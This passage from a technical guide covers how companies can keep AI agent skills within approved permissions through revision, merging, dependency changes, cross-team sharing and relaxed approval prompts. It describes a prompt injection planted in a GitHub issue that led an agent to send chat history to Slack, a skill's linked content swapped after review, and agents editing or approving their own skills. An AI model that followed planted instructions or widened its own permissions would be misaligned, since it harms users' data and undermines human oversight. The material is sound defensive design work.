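For the report skill, the host can allow calls within D ∩ C ∩ L without asking. It should also block calls outside L without asking, because the person running the weekly report may have no authority over who receives sales figures. The host then needs to prompt only for calls the software cannot interpret and for permitted actions that the company wants a person to confirm each time. Each prompt should show the files, the recipients and the source of the data. The company may want to drop some of these prompts after enough clean runs, but ten approvals in a row are weaker evidence for doing so than they seem.

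## Revising, merging and sharing skills without widening them

A skill can pass its admission check and later gain permissions that its original run never used. People and agents edit it, a distilling model merges it with similar skills, the programs it calls get new versions, and other teams copy it. After each of these, the company has to recheck that the skill stays within its limit.

### How permissions grow after admission

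Most revisions don't change a skill's permissions, but additions are more common than removals. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 public skills. The number of shell commands rose in 12% of the skills and fell in 4%. The number of metadata fields that control how a host loads a skill, including `allowed-tools`, rose in 8% and fell in 3%. The skills also got longer, and the number of commands grew roughly in proportion to the text. The true figures may be higher, because the study's software found only 13% of the commands in a hand-checked sample.

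Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks that called for a rule newly added to a skill. The agents took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the revised skill than with the old one. When a rule was deleted, eight models followed it 27 to 33 points less often in single answers. A revision can therefore widen a skill by removing a line such as "leave out customers' names", and an admission check that looks only for new calls will miss it.

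Li lists ten operations that change a skill library. Refining, merging, composing and rewriting can add calls to an existing skill. Abstracting, which turns a concrete procedure into a template, may add no calls but can replace a fixed folder with a variable. Even splitting a skill can widen access if each part keeps all the original skill's permissions.

### Merging two skills

Suppose an agent reads the staff's commission records in one run and writes a summary to a private folder. In another run, an agent reads the price list and uploads it to a customer's drive outside the company. Both runs succeed, and a distilling model merges them into one skill for preparing sales documents. The used sets are

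$$U_1 = \{\text{read commissions}, \text{write summary}\}, \qquad U_2 = \{\text{read prices}, \text{upload}\}.$$

The company has three choices:

| Choice | Permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union, $U_1 \cup U_2$ | All four | The skill can upload commission records to a customer's drive |
| Intersection, $U_1 \cap U_2$ | None | Neither job works |
| Separate skills | $U_1$ for one, $U_2$ for the other | Both jobs work, and neither skill can upload commission records |

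Every permission in the union comes from a successful run, but nobody has approved or tested the combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that permission to read data does not limit where a program then sends it. In its demonstration, an agent could read its conversation history and send Slack messages. An instruction planted in a GitHub issue supplied the recipient, and the user had authorised neither that recipient nor any transfer of the history to Slack. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) calls it "capability flow" when one legitimate skill finds the target and another acts on it.

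Current merging methods tend to produce a union of the original skills. *AutoSkill* (2026) tells its merging model to perform a "semantic union" of two skills, and the output has no field for permissions. *SkillEarth* (2026) allows only tools and parameters that appear in one of the original skills, so the model can't invent a tool, but the merged skill can include every tool from both. Its instructions also tell the model to leave out paths and filenames, which may be what kept the original skills narrow. *CODESKILL* (2026) checks that the conditions for using a merged skill are no broader than the original skills' conditions combined, but those conditions govern when an agent uses the skill, not what the skill is permitted to do.

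Merging can also lose restrictions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses two skills for speeding up matrix multiplication to illustrate how merging can remove task-specific details. One skill allowed a faster type of processor instruction only if it preserved the required numerical precision. A restriction such as "upload only the price list" could disappear in the same way.

One safeguard is a list of forbidden combinations. If $F$ contains "read confidential data" and "send data outside", a merged skill with declared set $D$ fails when

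$$F \subseteq D.$$

Neither run's used set contains both permissions, but their union does.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested a list like this on skills from ClawHub. Their software, SkillReact, checks for eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations of them. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination, but SkillReact flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651. People reviewed 200 of the flagged combinations and upheld about 18% after weighting, so the share of pairs with a real risk is probably nearer 4%. The study covers skills installed together, but a merged skill has the same combined capabilities.

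With so many false alarms, a match should send the merged skill to a person rather than block it automatically. A list also covers only the combinations that somebody thought of. A stricter rule is that the merged skill must fit within the limit of at least one of the originals:

$$D \subseteq L_1 \quad \text{or} \quad D \subseteq L_2.$$

Near-duplicates can usually meet this rule. Two runs of the weekly sales report use the same permissions, and together they give better evidence that the date in the filename has to vary. If one run added up the totals with a script and the other used the database, the merged skill should keep only one method, preferably the database because it avoids the shell.

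For each proposed merge, the company can follow this procedure:

1. Keep the skills separate unless they do the same job.
2. Carry over every restriction from both originals, including prohibitions and fixed paths.
3. Run the admission check on the merged skill and compare its permissions with each original limit.
4. If it fits within one of them, admit it under that limit.
5. If it fits within neither, keep the originals, or approve the combination for a new run and derive a new limit from that run.

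Each procedure in a skill that covers a whole domain should have its own limit, because no single run will have used everything in the skill. Trace2Skill, for example, may condense hundreds of runs into one skill. The host should enforce these limits separately, as it would for several skills loaded together.

Zep's service applies its scope rule only while a single attempt family supports the skill, so the rule stops applying when a merge brings in a second family. The company's own limit should therefore apply however many runs support a skill.

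### Revising a skill

Badhe and Tiwari treat an update as a new submission. Each version goes through admission again, including checks for changed permissions and dependencies, before it replaces the old one. For a distilled skill, the steps are:

1. Save the revision as a new version and keep the old one in use.
2. If the revision draws on a new run, derive that run's used set from its record. If it only edits the text, keep the existing limit.
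3. Check the whole skill again, including files that the revision did not touch.
4. Compare the new version with the approved limit. If it fits, let it replace the old version.
5. If it does not fit, remove the extra permission or make a separate request for it.

The request should name one person who can approve it. That person should have authority over the data or service concerned and should not be the revision's author. For the report skill, a request might look like this:

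```text
Skill: weekly sales report, version 4
Adds: mail the weekly file to sales-team@example.com
Reason: the team keeps asking where the report is
Evidence: run of 2026-12-14, with mail allowed for that run
Approver: head of sales
```

New permissions should be requested separately from improvements to a skill's wording, so that they don't go through unnoticed. The request should also list every permission added since the first version, because each increase can look modest compared with the previous version even when the total is large. For example, one revision might let the skill read last week's report, the next the whole reports folder, and a third the whole workspace, including the commission records.

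A revision meant to improve security needs the same check. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, scanned 876 security-related changes to public skills and counted the serious risks before and after each one:

| Scanner | Fewer risks | No change | More risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

Some of the changes that left the scan results the same may be real improvements that the scanners could not detect. Even so, an author calling a change a security fix is a poor reason to skip the check.

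Revisions that only narrow a skill can have a faster approval process. In Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve system, one model marks unsafe passages in a new skill and another may only delete or narrow them. In tests with OpenClaw, the system reduced harm in a fresh session of harmless tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but agents also completed fewer of those tasks. A variant that first tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks avoided most of that loss while cutting harm by 16 percentage points. A company could admit such repairs without a named approver, provided the deleted text was not itself a restriction.

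Agents that edit their own skills, as Hermes does by default, present a harder problem. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that an agent should not be able to change a loaded skill during a session. If it tries, the host asks for approval and logs the decision, along with a hash of the skill before and after the edit. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. An approved edit produces a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session because the old verification applies only to the exact contents that were verified.

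Chalef and colleagues make each version in Zep's service immutable, so an edit cannot silently alter a version that people have approved. When new evidence arrives, the distilling model can patch only the fields that the evidence supports, which reduces the risk of losing a useful detail in a complete rewrite. Reviewers see related changes as a group, and the service admits all of them or none.

In Zep's service, restoring an old version of a skill creates a new version. The company should check the restored version again, because it may have wider permissions than the one it replaces. Metere's design rejects an older signed version once the host has encountered a newer one, so nobody can regain a withdrawn permission by reinstalling an older version.

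### When something the skill calls changes

These rules apply when somebody edits the skill itself. In the earlier payment example, the invoice skill stayed the same and only the bank-transfer skill it relied on changed.

Zhu and Wang designed their system, ClosureBound, to catch this kind of change by tying each permission to the exact version of everything the skill uses:

1. The software traces everything the skill uses, including the links between items.
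2. It computes a hash of each item and each link, then combines them into a single code, $\rho$, for the whole graph.
3. A trusted authority issues a permission that contains $\rho$, the allowed effects, the purpose, the recipients and an expiry time.
4. Just before an action takes effect, the software traces everything again and compares the new code with the approved one.

In simplified form, an action with effect $e$ may proceed only if

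$$\rho_{\text{now}} = \rho_{\text{approved}} \quad \text{and} \quad e \in A_{\text{approved}} \cap A_{\text{current}},$$

where $A_{\text{approved}}$ is the set of effects in the permission and $A_{\text{current}}$ is the set that current policy and conditions allow. The new bank-transfer skill changes $\rho$, so the old permission no longer works. The software then lists what has been added, removed or changed, including any difference in declared effects. If it cannot work out that difference, it marks it as unknown. Somebody reviews the list and can issue a new permission, but nobody can edit the old one.

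Zhu and Wang also tested simpler checks on the 32 unsafe scenarios in their test set:

| What the software checks | Unsafe scenarios allowed |
|---|---|
| The skill's own metadata | 32 |
| The identity of the main skill | 26 |
| All dependencies, when the skill loads | 20 |
| Effects only, when the action happens | 16 |
| Dependencies and effects, when the agent prepares the action | 8 |
| ClosureBound's full check, when the action happens | 0 |

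The table shows what each check misses but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The 20 failures for the load-time check are a useful warning, because a dependency can change after a skill loads.

The proof behind ClosureBound assumes that the software has found every relevant dependency. The operator of an outside service may change its code without changing its address or published interface. ClosureBound cannot detect that change unless the service supplies reliable evidence of the version it is running. ClosureBound also accepts any approved version, even one that was harmful from the start.

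Of a skill's dependencies, linked content is especially easy to change. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which a security firm replaced a skill's linked content after review. For the report skill, the safest course is to copy any outside instructions into the skill's folder and review changes to them like any other revision.

When a permission covers only exact versions, even a harmless bug fix cancels it. Zhu and Wang suggest reusing the results for unchanged parts of the graph and using a trusted policy to approve a defined range of versions. "Whatever is latest" does not count as a range. A company that runs the report skill every week could pin its library versions and review updates together every few months, handling urgent security fixes sooner.

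### Sharing a skill with another team

Zep's service keeps each agent's records and skills in a separate area called a namespace, and namespaces share nothing by default. A person can publish a skill to another namespace in the same security domain, such as an organisation. The copy arrives as a candidate, and agents there cannot find it until it passes that namespace's admission policy.

That policy might not involve a person. By default, Zep admits every candidate that passes the automatic checks, although a namespace can require human approval for skills that use selected tools. Chalef and colleagues specify that this approval must come from an authenticated person and not from an API credential, so an agent with such a credential cannot approve its own skill. A company should require approval at least for skills that use the shell, send mail, upload files, make payments or change databases.

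Approving a skill's tools does not settle which resources it may use. Suppose the finance team copies the report skill into its own workspace, where outside auditors can read the `reports` folder. The path in the skill is the same, but writing there discloses the figures to different people. The finance team should replace every folder, table and account in the limit with its own, have the owner of each resource approve the change, and try the skill once before admitting it. The team may narrow the original limit without asking the sales team, but widening it requires the same kind of request as any other increase.

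### When someone deletes the evidence

A company may have to delete a run record because it contains personal data. In Zep's service, every skill that cites the deleted record or event becomes unavailable immediately. The service then schedules a repair of those skills and removes the deleted content in the background.

Withdrawal makes sense for permissions as well as privacy, because nobody can check a limit against a run once its record is gone. The company should keep a list of the skills that depend on each record, including merged skills and copies in other teams' libraries. If the report skill loses its only record, the company can rerun it once under the old limit, without the personal data, and derive the limit again from the new record.

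### How much clean use should count

After a skill has worked well for some time, the company may want fewer permission prompts. Suppose each use has the same chance of failure, $\varepsilon$, and the uses are independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean uses:

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

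For a skill that runs once a week, the results are:

| Clean uses in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 weeks |
| 29 | 9.8% | About 7 months |
| 59 | 5.0% | Just over a year |
| 149 | 2.0% | Nearly 3 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Almost 6 years |

The 25.9% is the highest failure rate that ten clean uses fail to rule out at this level of confidence, not the most likely rate. Taneja and Weber use this calculation to criticise the common rule of relaxing controls after ten approvals, which is the default in their product. They suggest 29 clean approvals for low-risk actions such as writing documentation, 59 for ordinary shell commands and 149 for changes such as merging code. One rejection resets the count. If the true failure rate were 5%, an agent would need about 392 approvals on average to get 59 in a row.

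Real uses are rarely independent. The report skill runs much the same query every week, so fifty clean reports may be little evidence of how it handles a week with missing data. The approvals were also given while a person could stop bad actions, and relaxing the prompts removes that safeguard. Even with a 1% failure rate, a weekly task has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year.

Zep's service uses a similar but more cautious calculation. Its trust value is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for a skill's success rate, counting only uses whose outcomes were independently confirmed. Ten successful uses with no failures give a value of about 72%. The trust value affects how established the service considers a skill, and a separate value affects its search ranking, but neither gives the skill more permissions.

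Clean use can justify fewer prompts only for the actions that the skill has performed. Creating fifty-nine weekly files provides no evidence about whether the skill can send mail safely. It has never sent any, so the upper bound on its failure rate for that action is 100%. Taneja and Weber therefore keep a separate count for each pairing of a resource and a type of action. The most serious types never qualify for fewer prompts, however good the skill's record, because they are irreversible.

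Metere ties approval prompts to verification instead of a count. An unverified skill needs approval for every irreversible action. Once an authorised signer has examined the skill and confirmed its declared permissions, the host can stop prompting for actions within those permissions. A higher verification level also requires adversarial tests, in which the changes the software detects must match the log of approved actions. That comparison covers the action and its target but not the content, so false totals written to the correct file would pass. Actions outside the declared permissions still need a person's approval, or fail under another of Metere's rules.

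For the report skill, the company could stop asking about new weekly files once it has enough clean runs to meet its tolerance for error. It should restart the count when a revision changes how the skill writes the file. If the head of sales later approves the mail step, the count for mail starts at zero.
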